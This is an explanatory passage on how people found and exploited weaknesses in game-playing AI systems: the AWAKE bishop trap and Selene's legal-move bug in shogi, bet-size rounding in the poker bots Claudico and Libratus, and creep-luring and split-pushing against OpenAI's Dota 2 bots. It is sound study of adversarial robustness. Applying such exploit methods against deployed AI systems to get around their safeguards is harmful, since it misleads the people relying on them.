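Syed offered $10,000 to the first program that could beat strong human players on ordinary hardware. From 2006, a program had to win at least two of three games against each of three people. David Fotland's program Bomb was the challenger for the first five years. It won three games and lost 40, some of them to opponents who had given up a piece at the start.

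Against a fixed bot, a player can repeat a plan that has already worked, especially if the bot answers the same moves in the same way. This can distort ratings. Someone who learns to beat one bot 90 percent of the time will settle about 380 points above it under the formula used earlier, even if he has not improved against people. The published rankings of the human defenders counted only games between humans, so they did not measure skill against bots. In 2014, Max Manual, an anti-computer specialist ranked 73rd, beat the program Ziltoid 2–1, matching the 12th-ranked player's result, though Manual had played too few people for his rank to be accurate.

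The challenge ended in 2015, when it was won by Sharp, a program by David Wu, who later created KataGo. Sharp won 27 of its 29 screening games against people, then won the challenge by taking its first two games against each of the three defenders. It finished 7–2 against them. Sharp used alpha-beta search with an evaluation that Wu wrote by hand after studying expert games. The humans therefore lost to a better version of the older design, before neural networks became dominant. Syed later offered another $10,000 for a program that learned Arimaa by self-play and could beat Sharp over ten games, but nobody has won it yet.

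## Shogi: professionals who prepared against frozen programs in 2015

Professional players of shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, had months to practise against frozen copies of the programs they faced in team matches in 2014 and 2015, as Kramnik had with Deep Fritz in 2002. They played five programs in each match, losing the first 4–1 and winning the second 3–2. In two of the three wins in 2015, the players exploited a flaw specific to one program. AWAKE put a bishop where its opponent could trap it, and Selene could not process a legal move.

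### Captured pieces and promotion

Each shogi player starts with 20 pieces on a nine-by-nine board and tries to checkmate the other's king. Players keep the pieces they capture and, instead of moving, can drop one onto an empty square as their own. Most pieces can promote to a stronger form when they move into, within or out of the three rows farthest from their owner. Promotion is usually optional. A bishop moves any distance diagonally, and a promoted bishop can also move one square forward, backward or sideways.

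Shogi is harder to search than chess because players can drop captured pieces back almost anywhere on the board. A position has roughly 80 legal moves on average. Some of the programs in the 2014 match examined about four million positions a second, or 720 million in three minutes. By the formula used earlier for chess, that covers only about nine half-moves. The programs looked much further ahead along a few lines, but only by skipping most of the possible moves. Some entrants in the 2013 match had listed depths of 18 moves or more.

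### The Denou-sen and the frozen programs

The Denou-sen, a series of matches between professionals and programs, ran from 2012 to 2017. It began after Kunio Yonenaga, a retired champion who headed the Japan Shogi Association, watched a program called Bonkras win the 2011 computer championship and offered to play it (Takizawa, 2020, *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)(6)*).

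Yonenaga prepared with a computer that had Bonkras installed. Bonanza's developer, whose program Bonkras was developed from, also told him that programs in this family behaved oddly if the second player opened with a move such as the king one square diagonally forward. Yonenaga tried this in practice and then in the match in January 2012. For a while he seemed to be containing Bonkras's pieces, but it broke out and won with a forced checkmate. The tip helped him in the opening at most, and he still had to outplay Bonkras afterwards.

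Right after losing, Yonenaga announced a match between five professionals and five programs. It took place in 2013, and no common rule required the professionals to be given copies of the programs for practice. The Japan Times' *Pro shogi players defeated by computer programs* (2013) reported that the professionals won one game, drew one and lost three. Hiroyuki Miura, the highest-ranked of them, relied on established openings instead of anti-computer play. He had the better position early on but lost to GPS Shogi.

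The organisers changed the conditions for 2014. The programs qualified through a tournament in November 2013, and their developers could not change them afterwards. The professionals then practised against them until the match began in March. Professionals in the 2015 match also received the exact program they would face.

Freezing the program means that a weakness found in practice will still be there in the match. When the champion Akira Watanabe played Bonanza in 2007, he studied its old games, but its developer had since improved it and it ran on a faster computer. Watanabe won, though he had prepared for a weaker opponent. With a frozen copy, a professional can repeat an opening dozens of times and count how often the program goes wrong. If it makes the same mistake in 30 of 40 games, he can plan a game around it, as long as his position is still playable in the other ten.

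The time limit also took human needs into account. In a lecture, *人工知能について思うこと*, the professional Kimura explained that the 2017 match gave each player five hours because three seemed a little short and six would have tired the human. Once a player's five hours ran out, they had one minute per move. The 2014 and 2015 matches used the same limits.

### Akutsu and the trapped bishop

The professionals won the first two games in 2015 and lost the next two, so the fifth game, on 11 April, decided the match. Chikara Akutsu moved first against AWAKE, whose author had trained to become a professional.

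Akutsu used a trap that an amateur had already demonstrated. Before the match, members of the public could play AWAKE for a cash prize, and the amateur had won by getting it to drop a bishop deep in his territory. AWAKE's developer therefore knew about the weakness, but the rules did not allow him to fix it. Akutsu had his own copy of the program and could check that the trap still worked.

AWAKE had to capture a bishop before it could drop one. Akutsu then left a gap as bait near the right-hand corner of his own side of the board. A bishop dropped there would already be within the three rows where it could promote, so AWAKE could threaten to promote it on the next move. This looks attractive because a promoted bishop is one of the strongest pieces in the game.

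A bishop near a corner has few ways out because the edges of the board cut off some of its diagonals and the opponent's pieces can block or guard the others. Promotion lets it reach a few more squares, but Akutsu could guard those too and then attack the bishop. He didn't have to capture it at once, as long as it couldn't escape.

Losing a bishop is worse in shogi than in chess because the opponent can then use it. If a bishop is worth 8 points, AWAKE loses 8 and its opponent gains 8, which changes the balance by 16. Whatever AWAKE captured in the corner would have reduced this loss but probably not made up for it.

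AWAKE's search apparently missed the trap because of the horizon effect. The loss follows only after several moves that capture nothing and give no check, and a selective search tends to spend little time on such moves. In the position where the search stopped, AWAKE would still have a strong piece inside enemy territory.

This was a blind spot, and it was much easier to exploit than KataGo's misjudgement of rings. Akutsu got the drop he wanted during the opening.

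AWAKE's developer resigned after 21 moves, 11 by Akutsu and ten by AWAKE. Games in the 2013 and 2014 matches had lasted between 83 and 230 moves. AWAKE's game ended so early that nobody saw Akutsu turn his advantage into a win. He would have been a clear favourite, but he might still have had to play for hours against a program that calculated far better than him.

AWAKE's developer had reportedly decided in advance to resign if the program made the drop. He objected to a professional resorting to a known trap that an amateur had already used. Akutsu reportedly said that he would not normally play this way and had felt uneasy about it. But the team score was 2–2, so he had a strong reason to choose the line most likely to win. Their disagreement is part of a wider dispute about whether such exploits are legitimate play.

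The match later inspired the feature film *AWAKE* (JFDB), released in Japan in December 2020. After losing to a rival, its main character gives up on becoming a professional and starts a new life. The film is fiction, so its scenes are not evidence of what Akutsu or the program's author thought.

### Nagase and the bishop that did not promote

Takuya Nagase had beaten Selene three weeks earlier, on 21 March. The Kindai University lecture slides *ルール通りに動くゲームAIの作成* use the end of that game to warn students about incomplete lists of legal moves.

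Selene had just played a pawn to a square near its king. Nagase captured the pawn with his bishop, giving check, and chose not to promote. The move was legal, but Selene failed to recognise it. Instead of dealing with the check, Selene put a silver general on the other side of the board. A player who leaves the king in check loses, so Selene lost the game.

Refusing to promote a bishop normally makes no sense, because a promoted bishop can do everything an ordinary one can and more. The exceptions come from a rule that forbids a player to give checkmate by dropping a pawn. The slides include two examples from professional play:

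- In 1983, Koji Tanigawa moved a bishop without promoting it. A few moves later he dropped a pawn to give check. With a promoted bishop on the board, the drop would have been checkmate and therefore illegal.
- In 2008, a player named Sugimoto used the same rule in defence against Watanabe. He captured with a bishop and left it unpromoted, so that Watanabe could not drop a pawn in front of his king. The drop would have been an illegal checkmate. A promoted bishop could have captured the pawn, which would have made the drop legal, and Watanabe would then have taken the bishop.

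Leaving a bishop unpromoted is so rarely the better choice that a programmer can easily forget the option or leave it out to save time. If a bishop can move to six squares where it may promote, a complete list has twelve moves, while the shorter list has only the six promotions, which are almost always at least as good. The shorter list does little harm when the program chooses its own moves. But if the program also uses that list to interpret the opponent's moves, it can't recognize a move that leaves the bishop unpromoted. Selene probably failed to update its board after such a move and chose a reply to the previous position.

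Nagase is generally thought to have been winning already, though the final moves can't confirm this because Selene lost by breaking a rule instead of answering the check. Nagase did not need the fault to continue his attack, since a promoted bishop would have given the same check. If Selene had understood the move, Nagase would have had a slightly weaker bishop in what was probably still a winning position. The fault ended the game before he could make a mistake.

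Selene failed because of a software fault rather than a misjudged position. It could not represent the move, and its author could have fixed this by adding the missing moves to the list. AWAKE implemented the rules correctly and could process every move Akutsu made. To stop it from dropping the bishop, its author would have had to improve its search or evaluation, or add a special rule for that opening.

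A player could exploit AWAKE's weakness in the opening to win material from an equal position. Exploiting Selene's required a bishop, rook or pawn that could promote, in a position where ignoring that piece's move would hurt Selene's position, and Nagase had to play well enough to get there.

### How much the practice helped

Takizawa lists the results of all the Denou-sen matches:

| Year | Hours per player | Professionals' wins | Losses | Draws |
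|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2013 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2014 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2015 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2016 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2017 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The professionals did best in 2015, when they could practise against frozen programs, but they had lost 4–1 under the same arrangement a year earlier. Five games are also too few to establish a change. If each professional had a 20 percent chance of winning, as the 2014 result suggests, a team would still win at least three of five games about 6 percent of the time.

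Individual games give better evidence that practice could help. In 2014, Masayuki Toyoshima beat the program YSS in 83 moves, using only two hours and eight minutes of his five hours of thinking time. The four professionals who lost that year each used more than four and a half hours. Toyoshima's speed suggests that he had worked out much of the game in advance.

Professionals had mixed results in rematches. Kohei Funae lost to the program Tsutsukana in April 2013 but beat the same version in December. Tatsuya Sugai lost to the program Shueso in March 2014 and lost again in July, in a game that ended almost 20 hours after it began.

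*現役プロ棋士に勝ち越したコンピュータ将棋* (2013) reports that GPS Shogi used about 700 computers, most of them iMacs, when it beat Miura. From 2014, each program also had to run on a single processor. Ponanza examined about 30 million positions a second in 2013 and only three million in 2014, but it won in both years. Despite this restriction, the professionals' score was worse in 2014 than in 2013, perhaps because the programs had improved in other ways.

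The programs that lost to professionals in 2015 were not poor by the standards of the time. Three weeks after losing to Akutsu, AWAKE finished third of 39 entrants in the world computer championship. Apery, which had lost to Shintaro Saito in the first game of the match, finished fourth. Selene reached the final of eight but lost all its games there. The developers may have updated their programs in the meantime, but AWAKE was clearly a strong program with one very serious weakness. Other programs would rarely have exposed it, since they chose moves they rated highly and did not set traps for AWAKE in particular.

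Without the results against AWAKE and Selene, the professionals would have had one win and two losses in 2015. They might still have won the match, because Nagase was probably winning anyway and Akutsu might have won with a normal opening. Akutsu's game is the only one of the five in which practice with a frozen copy and a known blind spot plausibly decided the result almost on their own.

Professionals had no comparable opportunity against Ponanza, which won all seven of its Denou-sen games against them between 2013 and 2017. Amahiko Sato, who held the Meijin title, one of the most prestigious in shogi, borrowed a copy before the 2017 match. According to JapanesePod101's *Showdown Between AI and Shogi Master*, a language lesson about the match, he played it more than 150 times and rarely won. He then lost both match games and said Ponanza was beyond the level of current professionals.

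The Information Processing Society of Japan had already decided that programs had caught up with the best players. *コンピュータ将棋プロジェクトの終了宣言* (Matsubara, 2015) announced the end of the society's computer shogi project in the same year that the professionals won their team match. Matsubara suggested that researchers now build programs that could give players of any strength a good game, teach people effectively, or learn from games between computers instead of human games.

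## Poker: professionals searching for weaknesses in Claudico and Libratus

Shogi professionals could test a suspected weakness dozens of times at home before a match. The poker professionals who played Carnegie Mellon University's programs Claudico in 2015 and Libratus in 2017 searched for weaknesses mostly during the match, using results that depended heavily on luck. They found real weaknesses in Claudico and finished ahead of it. Libratus repaired some of its weaknesses overnight and beat them by a clear margin.

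### Hidden cards and bluffing

Both matches used heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game. Each hand starts with two compulsory bets, the big blind from one player and the small blind, half as large, from the other. Each player gets two private cards. Five shared cards then appear face up, the first three together and the other two one at a time. The players bet before the first three cards and again after each stage. They can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise by any amount up to all their chips. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins. In both matches, the big blind was 100 chips and each player began every hand with 20,000.

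Chess and Go players see the whole position, but poker players can't see each other's cards, so the value of a bet depends partly on how often the player makes the same bet with other cards. Suppose a program bets 100 chips into a pot of 100 on the last round, either with an unbeatable hand or as a bluff. An opponent who calls wins 200 chips against a bluff and loses 100 otherwise. If exactly a third of these bets are bluffs, calling and folding both earn nothing on average, so knowing the program's habits doesn't help the opponent.

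An equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average, balances every decision in this way. A program that gets close enough to one loses little, even to an opponent who knows its entire strategy. But *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018), the main paper on Libratus, puts the size of the no-limit game at 10^161 decision points, far too many to solve directly. Programs of the time therefore solved a simplified game that grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. If an opponent bet some other amount, the program rounded it to one of those sizes.

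### Win rates and luck

Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The professionals won 732,713 chips from Claudico in 80,000 hands, which is 9.16 chips, or about 92 thousandths of a big blind, per hand. Someone who folded every hand would lose 750 thousandths per hand, the average of one big blind and half a big blind.

Luck makes small differences hard to detect. The significance figures for the two matches imply that results varied by roughly 14 big blinds from hand to hand, even after the organisers had taken steps to reduce luck. If the hands are independent, the typical error in an average over n hands, measured in thousandths of a big blind, is about

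$$\frac{14{,}000}{\sqrt{n}}$$

| Hands played | Typical error in the win rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 440 |
| 6,000 (an average day against Libratus) | 180 |
| 80,000 (the Claudico match) | 50 |
| 120,000 (the Libratus match) | 40 |

So a player could be 300 thousandths ahead after 1,000 hands without having any advantage.

### The weaknesses in Claudico

In April and May 2015, Doug Polk, Bjorn Li, Dong Kim and Jason Les, all among the leading specialists in two-player no-limit Texas hold 'em, each played 20,000 hands against Claudico. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* (Ganzfried, 2015) gives a developer's account of what went wrong.

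Claudico is Latin for "I limp", which in poker means calling the big blind at the start of a hand instead of raising. In Business Insider's *Poker players are getting much better thanks to AI*, Les explains that Claudico limped with too many bad hands, so limping gave away that its hand was weak. The professionals could respond by raising. Noam Brown, one of the developers, later said in Pempus's interview *Poker Bot That Dominated Humans In Heads-Up Could Soon Win At Six-Max* that this had produced a big part of their winnings.

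Ganzfried, however, understood from the players' own analysis that Claudico had made a profit overall on the hands it limped. Both could be right if Claudico would have earned more by playing those hands differently, but neither man gives figures.

Polk considered the rounding of bets Claudico's biggest weakness. If a bet was a fraction x of the pot, and the nearest sizes in the simplified game were A below it and B above it, Claudico treated the bet as A with probability

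$$f(x) = \frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}$$

and as B otherwise. For example, a bet of 100 into a pot of 500 is 0.2 of the pot. If the nearest sizes were 0 and 0.25, Claudico would treat the bet as 0 one time in six and respond as if the opponent had not bet.

The mistake could grow during a hand because Claudico kept using the wrong pot size. In one hand, it had put in nearly 10,000 chips but was following a strategy for a pot in which it had put in about 7,000. It folded an ace and a four, although it needed only about a 25 percent chance of winning to make a call profitable and had about a 33 percent chance against its opponent's pair of nines.

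In another hand, Claudico made a similar mistake after a rounding choice that had only a 3 percent probability. A player can't force such an error in a given hand, but can profit over thousands of hands by repeatedly betting awkward amounts.

Claudico also chose poor hands for very large bluffs. If three of the shared cards are spades, holding a spade makes it less likely that the opponent has a spade flush and will call. Claudico's calculations for the last round largely left this out, and it once bet about 19,000 chips into a pot of 1,700 with a hand that lacked a spade. The developers removed the largest bets partway through the match. Kim told Ganzfried afterwards that the players' analysis showed Claudico had been making money from those bets, so this weakness had apparently not yet cost it anything.

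### A human win or a statistical tie

The organisers used mirrored cards to reduce the effect of luck. Polk and Les formed one pair, and Kim and Li the other. Claudico played one member of each pair with the cards that the other member held against it. If one human won 5,000 chips with two aces against two kings, but his partner lost 10,000 with the kings against the aces, the pair was 5,000 behind. Mirroring removed much of the advantage of being dealt better cards, but the two versions of a hand could still develop differently.

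Li finished 529,033 chips ahead, Polk 213,671 and Kim 70,491, while Les lost 80,482. Polk said "Humans won!" and credited weaknesses the team had found and exploited, according to CBS News' *World's Top Poker Players Prevail Over CMU's Computer*. Tuomas Sandholm, who led Claudico's development, called the match a "statistical draw". The university's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called it a "statistical tie".

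Ganzfried disagreed with his colleagues' wording and called the result a relatively decisive human win, significant at the 90 percent level but not at 95 percent.

His description is better. With a typical error of about 50, a result of 92 is compatible with a true advantage anywhere from about zero to 190 thousandths. The result missed the 95 percent threshold, so luck remains a possible explanation, but that doesn't show that the two sides were equal. The announcement also compared the humans' lead with the $170 million in nominal bets, which makes the lead look tiny but doesn't help measure how much of it was luck.

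### The rematch against Libratus

Brown and Sandholm built Libratus for a second match in January 2017. Les and Kim returned, joined by Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, and the four professionals played 120,000 hands over 20 days. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*, they agreed to play for more days, and to play two hands at once, so that luck would be less likely to decide the result. They again used mirrored cards, with one member of each pair in a separate room.

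Libratus won by 1,766,250 chips, or 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and finished ahead of all four players. Brown and Sandholm put the probability of such a result by chance at 0.0002 if the hands are independent. They acknowledge that the hands weren't quite independent, because both sides adapted during the match, but the margin is more than three times the typical error.

Libratus corrected many of Claudico's weaknesses. In the last two betting rounds, it considered every hand separately and calculated a new response to the exact amount its opponent had bet.

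*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) tested this method in a smaller poker game. The program's strategy covered bets of half the pot and the whole pot, but its opponent could also bet three-quarters. When the program rounded that bet to one of the two sizes it covered, the best possible opponent could win 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand. When it calculated a new response to each three-quarters bet, the figure fell to 119.

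On the first two betting rounds, Libratus still mostly followed a strategy calculated in advance, so it had to round unusual bets. Its strategy included many more bet sizes for those rounds, which made the rounding errors smaller.

### Real and imaginary holes

The professionals met every night to study the day's hands and plan for the next day. According to Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017), they lacked the displays they normally used online, which counted how often an opponent folded or raised. Without these, McAulay said, they couldn't tell during play whether Libratus was really folding less or they were imagining it. They kept to their plan until they could check in the evening, which he said cost them a lot of money.

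By the end of the sixth day, the professionals were only about 50,000 chips behind Libratus. Their data suggested that it responded badly to a certain size of reraise, so they decided to reraise almost constantly, and they lost heavily. Kim remembered reraising with every hand, while Brown remembered it as about 80 percent of hands.

Brown thought the weakness had never existed and that the players had mistaken noise for a pattern. That mistake is easy to make with few hands and many possible weaknesses to check. If players test 40 possible weaknesses, none of them real, about two will look significant at the 95 percent level by chance.

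Sandholm told Engadget that such attacks failed because Libratus was repairing itself in the background. That can't explain why the players lost on the first day they constantly reraised, because Libratus added its repairs overnight. The players also said they had been unlucky that day.

But the professionals had found one real hole in Libratus, which responded poorly to some sizes of opening raise. For example, it might have strategies for raises to 2.5 and 3 times the big blind, but would treat a raise to 2.75 times as a raise to 3 times. Brown had expected this to matter little, but later called it a fairly substantial hole.

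Each night, a program ranked the humans' bet sizes by how often they had used them and how far each was from a size Libratus already had calculated responses to. It usually selected three and calculated responses to them on a supercomputer. If a calculation was accurate enough by morning, Libratus used the new responses that day. Aupperlee reports in *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world* that large holes sometimes took more than one night to fix. Kim said the team was "literally one step behind Libratus every day".

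The professionals could win much from an awkward bet size only by using it often, and frequent use moved it up the list for repair. The repairs were also easier to complete than KataGo's, because an unusual bet differs from a familiar one only in size, while rings of stones come in countless shapes. Libratus's new responses were meant to hold up against any opponent. It did not try to exploit the mistakes of particular players, though some of the professionals suspected that it did.

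It is hard to tell how much these repairs contributed, because nobody ran the match with an unrepaired version for comparison. After six days, which would be 36,000 hands at an even pace, Libratus led by only 50,000 chips. At its eventual average win rate, it would have led by about 530,000, with a typical error of about 270,000. The smaller lead suggests that the humans were exploiting something real, but luck could also explain it.

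In tests, Libratus had beaten Claudico by 100 to 120 thousandths of a big blind per hand, only a little more than the humans' margin of 92 in 2015, so Brown expected a close match between Libratus and the humans. He concluded afterwards that he had underestimated how much of the humans' margin came from exploiting Claudico. Libratus didn't have the same weaknesses, so the humans had much less to gain from looking for them.

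### Measuring losses with local best response

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested how much strong programs could lose to an opponent that knew their strategies. Their method, local best response, tracks the probability that the program holds each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. After each action by the program, it looks up how often the program would take that action with each pair and updates the probabilities.

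As an invented example, suppose that 20 percent of the program's possible hands are strong, and that it bets with 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the others. After a bet, the probability that it has a strong hand is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69 percent.

Local best response then calculates the expected profit from each of its own actions, assuming that nobody bets again afterwards. If there is no bet to match, the value of betting a chips into a pot of P is

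$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\left[w(P+a)-(1-w)a\right]$$

where f is the probability that the program folds and w is the bettor's probability of winning if the program calls. Suppose the program folds half the time, and the bettor wins only 30 percent of the hands in which it calls. A bet of 100 into a pot of 100 is then still worth 45 chips. The method picks the action with the highest value.

| Program | Loss when the method could only fold or call | Largest measured loss when it could also bet |
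|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean, 2013 | 1,048 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean, 2014 | 721 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot, 2016 | 522 | 4,020 |
| Act1, 2016 | 407 | 3,302 |

The losses are in thousandths of a big blind per hand. All four programs could lose more than four times as much as a player who folded every hand. Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in the 2016 computer championship, where the winning margin in each match among the top three was less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Slumbot had also beaten Act1, although Act1 lost less in this test. Results between programs are therefore a poor guide to how much a program could lose to the opponent best able to exploit it.

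These figures are only minimums because the method doesn't plan ahead. Against a program that distinguished every hand but was built with only a few bet sizes, the method lost 536 thousandths when restricted to those sizes, although a perfect opponent under the same restriction would have won 90. When it could choose from 56 sizes, the method won 2,403, which again shows how much a program can lose by rounding bets.

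### Why people could not use most of these weaknesses

Lisý and Bowling did not test Claudico, but its strategy also came from a simplified version of the game. If Claudico could have lost as much as Act1, the professionals won less than 3 percent of what they could have won.

Local best response uses what the program would do with every possible hand, which no player at the table knows. A player sees one action at a time and often never learns which cards the program held. According to Spice and Watts, Claudico's strategy took up about two terabytes, more than even its developers could analyse.

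A person would have to estimate the program's habits from experience. Suppose a program should call a certain bet half the time but calls it only 40 percent of the time. A player would need to see about 100 similar cases before that difference was twice the typical sampling error. Even 20,000 hands may not include that many, because the cards and earlier bets keep changing.

Most of the losses that Lisý and Bowling measured came from grouping different hands together. To exploit this, a player would have to know which hands the program grouped in each situation, then update 1,326 probabilities after every action. The professionals had more success with limping and unusual bet sizes because these came up often, were easy to see and called for a simple response.

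Libratus randomly changed its bet sizes by up to 8 percent between hands, which made it harder to collect useful observations. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* reports Kim's estimate that it mixed 10 or 15 sizes where a human would usually have one or two. Libratus probably still had weaknesses. Brown guessed that a perfect player might beat it by 150 thousandths of a big blind per hand, but said the figure could be from 50 to 500.

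### Later poker programs

Later programs were harder to exploit in the early betting rounds, where the professionals had found their one real weakness. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) introduced a way to calculate strategies during play without following every possibility to the end of the hand, which reduces the computation needed. A program can therefore calculate a response to an unusual bet early in the hand, which would have taken too much computation for Libratus. A program using the new method beat earlier leading programs with far less computing power. DeepStack, which researchers developed independently at about the same time as Libratus, already calculated responses in every round. It had beaten professionals, though not specialists in the two-player game.

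*DecisionHoldem* (2022) describes an open-source program that also calculates strategies during play. The program beat Slumbot and OpenStack, and its developers released a platform where people can play against it. But as the results for Slumbot and Act1 show, wins over other programs can't establish how much a program would lose to an opponent that set out to exploit it. It is still unknown whether professionals with weeks to play and a shared record of every hand could find a usable weakness in a newer program.

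## Dota 2 and StarCraft II: unusual strategies against self-trained bots

Libratus's developers could repair a weakness overnight before the same four professionals came back. OpenAI instead opened its Dota 2 bots to thousands of strangers, who could share what worked. Unlike chess and Go engines, these bots and DeepMind's StarCraft II bot, AlphaStar, don't search. A neural network takes in the state of the game and picks an action several times a second, so the bots can't use extra search to make up for a misjudgement.

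In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one hero, and a team wins by destroying the other's main building, the Ancient. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march from each base along three lanes lined with towers. Players earn gold by killing enemy creeps and spend it on items. Each team sees only the area around its own units and buildings.

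### The one-against-one bot of 2017

OpenAI began with a shorter version of Dota 2, in which two heroes fight in a single lane. A player wins by killing the other hero twice or destroying a tower. The bot learned mainly by playing against itself, and OpenAI limited it to a few dozen sets of items during training.

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports its bot's results from the week of The International, the game's world championship, in August. The bot beat Arteezy, a top player, 10–0 and the one-against-one specialist Sumail 6–0, then beat the former world champion Dendi 2–0.

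Another professional, Pajkatt, lost 2–1 that Monday but won one game by buying a magic wand much earlier than players normally do. The wand stores charges that heal its owner when used. He lured the bot into a fight and healed himself during it. The bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played anyone with an early wand.

OpenAI added Pajkatt's items to the training list. By Thursday, the bot was casting its attack spells from outside its opponent's view, which stops a wand from gaining charges. OpenAI's team didn't know about that rule until Sumail pointed out what the bot was doing. The bot had probably learned this by playing against copies of itself that carried wands.

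Self-play also produced an exploit that week. On Wednesday, the newest bot kept losing a lot of health to the first wave of creeps because it was baiting other copies of itself into attacking too aggressively. Further self-play taught the bot to counter this, but Arteezy was due that afternoon, so the team used Monday's version for the first wave and finished the swap 20 minutes before he arrived.

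Sumail called the bot unbeatable. OpenAI then let people at the championship try to beat it by any means, and in more than 1,000 games they found three methods that worked.

The oddest strategy was to ignore the bot and run past its outer towers to where its creeps appeared. A player could get each new group to chase him instead of going down the lane, until dozens were following him around the map. Eventually the bot's tower fell, presumably because the player's own creeps kept reaching it with few enemy creeps to stop them. A bot that tried this for a few seconds during self-play would only have fallen behind in gold, so the training games are unlikely to have included the full strategy.

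Other players bought an Orb of Venom and a Wind Lace, which made them much faster than the bot at the start. They could catch it for an early kill and then needed only one more to win. The last method was to hit the bot with three to five razes, attacks that strike at a fixed distance in front of the hero, before either side had gained a level.

Landing that many razes takes a lot of skill. OpenAI says several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 managed it, at a time when 58 percent of players were rated below 3,000. It does not say how many people beat the bot, so a success rate can't be calculated from the 1,000 games. Luring creeps appears to need much less fighting skill, which makes it the clearest exploit of a blind spot among the three. A strategy could be unusual and still fail, as when one player tried to distract the bot with a rush of couriers, the units that deliver items.

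OpenAI thought it could fix these weaknesses the same way it had fixed the one Pajkatt found, but it was already turning to the five-player game. It argued that such tactics would not count as exploits in that game, and that a bot would have to handle situations it had never encountered.

### OpenAI Five's known weaknesses

The five-player bot, OpenAI Five, trained for ten months. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it played against the newest version of itself in 80 percent of training games and against older versions in the rest. The team also randomized the heroes and items so that Five would face a wider range of opponents than self-play alone would produce.

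People had noticed weaknesses in the Dota 2 bots by 2018. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* describes a match in which a human used Fissure, a spell that creates a temporary wall, to block a bot's path, and the bot stood still and died. Players also escaped easily by turning invisible. The bots placed wards, items that reveal part of the map, in useless spots, but they still won in 24 minutes.

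In August 2018, a team that included four current or former professionals won one game out of three against OpenAI's Dota 2 bots. OpenAI (2018) notes that the audience chose the bots' heroes for that game and deliberately picked badly. Against such a poor lineup, the humans did not have to find a weakness in how the bots played.

The developers discussed some of the causes in a Reddit question-and-answer thread opened by nadipity, a team member. One commenter pointed out that the bots received no information about the position of Fissure or of Shrapnel, a spell that damages everyone inside an area. They could detect Fissure's wall only by failing to walk through it, and they walked into Shrapnel and left once they were hurt. A developer agreed, adding that the team had missed some observations when connecting the bots to the game. These failures were closer to a software fault than a blind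 spot, because better judgement could not have made up for the missing information.

A script written by the team bought wards whether the bots needed them or not. The developers suspected that the bots had learned to drop several in one place just to make room for better items.

In April 2019, OpenAI Five played OG, the reigning world champions. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG chose heroes to exploit the bots' suspected weaknesses against early ambushes and random events. One OG player used Riki, a hero who can turn invisible, and another killed the bots' creeps before the creeps reached the fighting.

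OG led by 19 kills to 16 after 18 minutes of the first game. "I thought we had game one for sure," said OG's captain, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein (The Register, 2019). He had wanted to split the bots up, but they won the group fights that followed and took the match 2–0. Irpan (2019) points out that OG was then only 11th in one ranking of teams, but it was still far stronger than almost any team Five met the following week.

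### The public arena

OpenAI (2019) said that clever strategies could beat its 2017 bot, but that it didn't know whether the same was true of OpenAI Five. To find out, it let anyone play Five online from 18 to 21 April. The bots won 7,215 games and lost 42.

| What is counted | Total | Human successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 7,257 | 42 | 0.6% |
| Games that neither side abandoned | 4,117 | 42 | 1.0% |
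| Teams | 3,193 | 29 | 0.9% |

The second row leaves out 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. Berner and colleagues count these as wins for Five, since people often gave up when they were losing, sometimes as soon as both sides had chosen heroes. A few left for technical or personal reasons. Whether or not these games are counted, humans won at most about one game in a hundred.

GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that humans first won after 459 games. ONE Esports identifies the winners as Alpha Red, a professional Thai team that won in 45 minutes, and mentions allegations that the human side had cheated.

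One team beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row. That leaves at most 32 wins for the other 28 successful teams, so at least 24 teams won exactly once. A single win is weak evidence of an exploit, since a strong team may just have had a good game. According to GamesBeat, the 115 people who beat Five had an average rating of 6,500, above the roughly 5,000 that OpenAI gave as the threshold for the top 5 percent of players.

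Players used Reddit and Discord to share the weaknesses they found, but this seems to have helped other teams only a little. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* says three teams had beaten OpenAI Five after the first 1,000 games. Another 26 did so in the remaining 6,257 games, or about four per thousand.

### A method that won ten games in a row

According to ONE Esports, the most successful team avoided fighting all five bots at once and pushed down one lane to attack buildings, a strategy called split-pushing. If the bots came after them, the players turned invisible and escaped.

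They also killed the bots' creeps before they reached the humans' base. In Dota 2, buildings are much harder to damage unless the attackers have creeps nearby, so bots that arrived without them made slow progress. Once the bots' Ancient was exposed, the humans destroyed it quickly with items chosen for damaging buildings. The bots did not react fast enough to defend it.

OpenAI Five's habits were badly suited to playing a team that refused to fight and attacked somewhere else. Berner and colleagues report that Five relied heavily on large group battles. Most of its training opponents were copies with the same preference, so it probably had little practice against this strategy.

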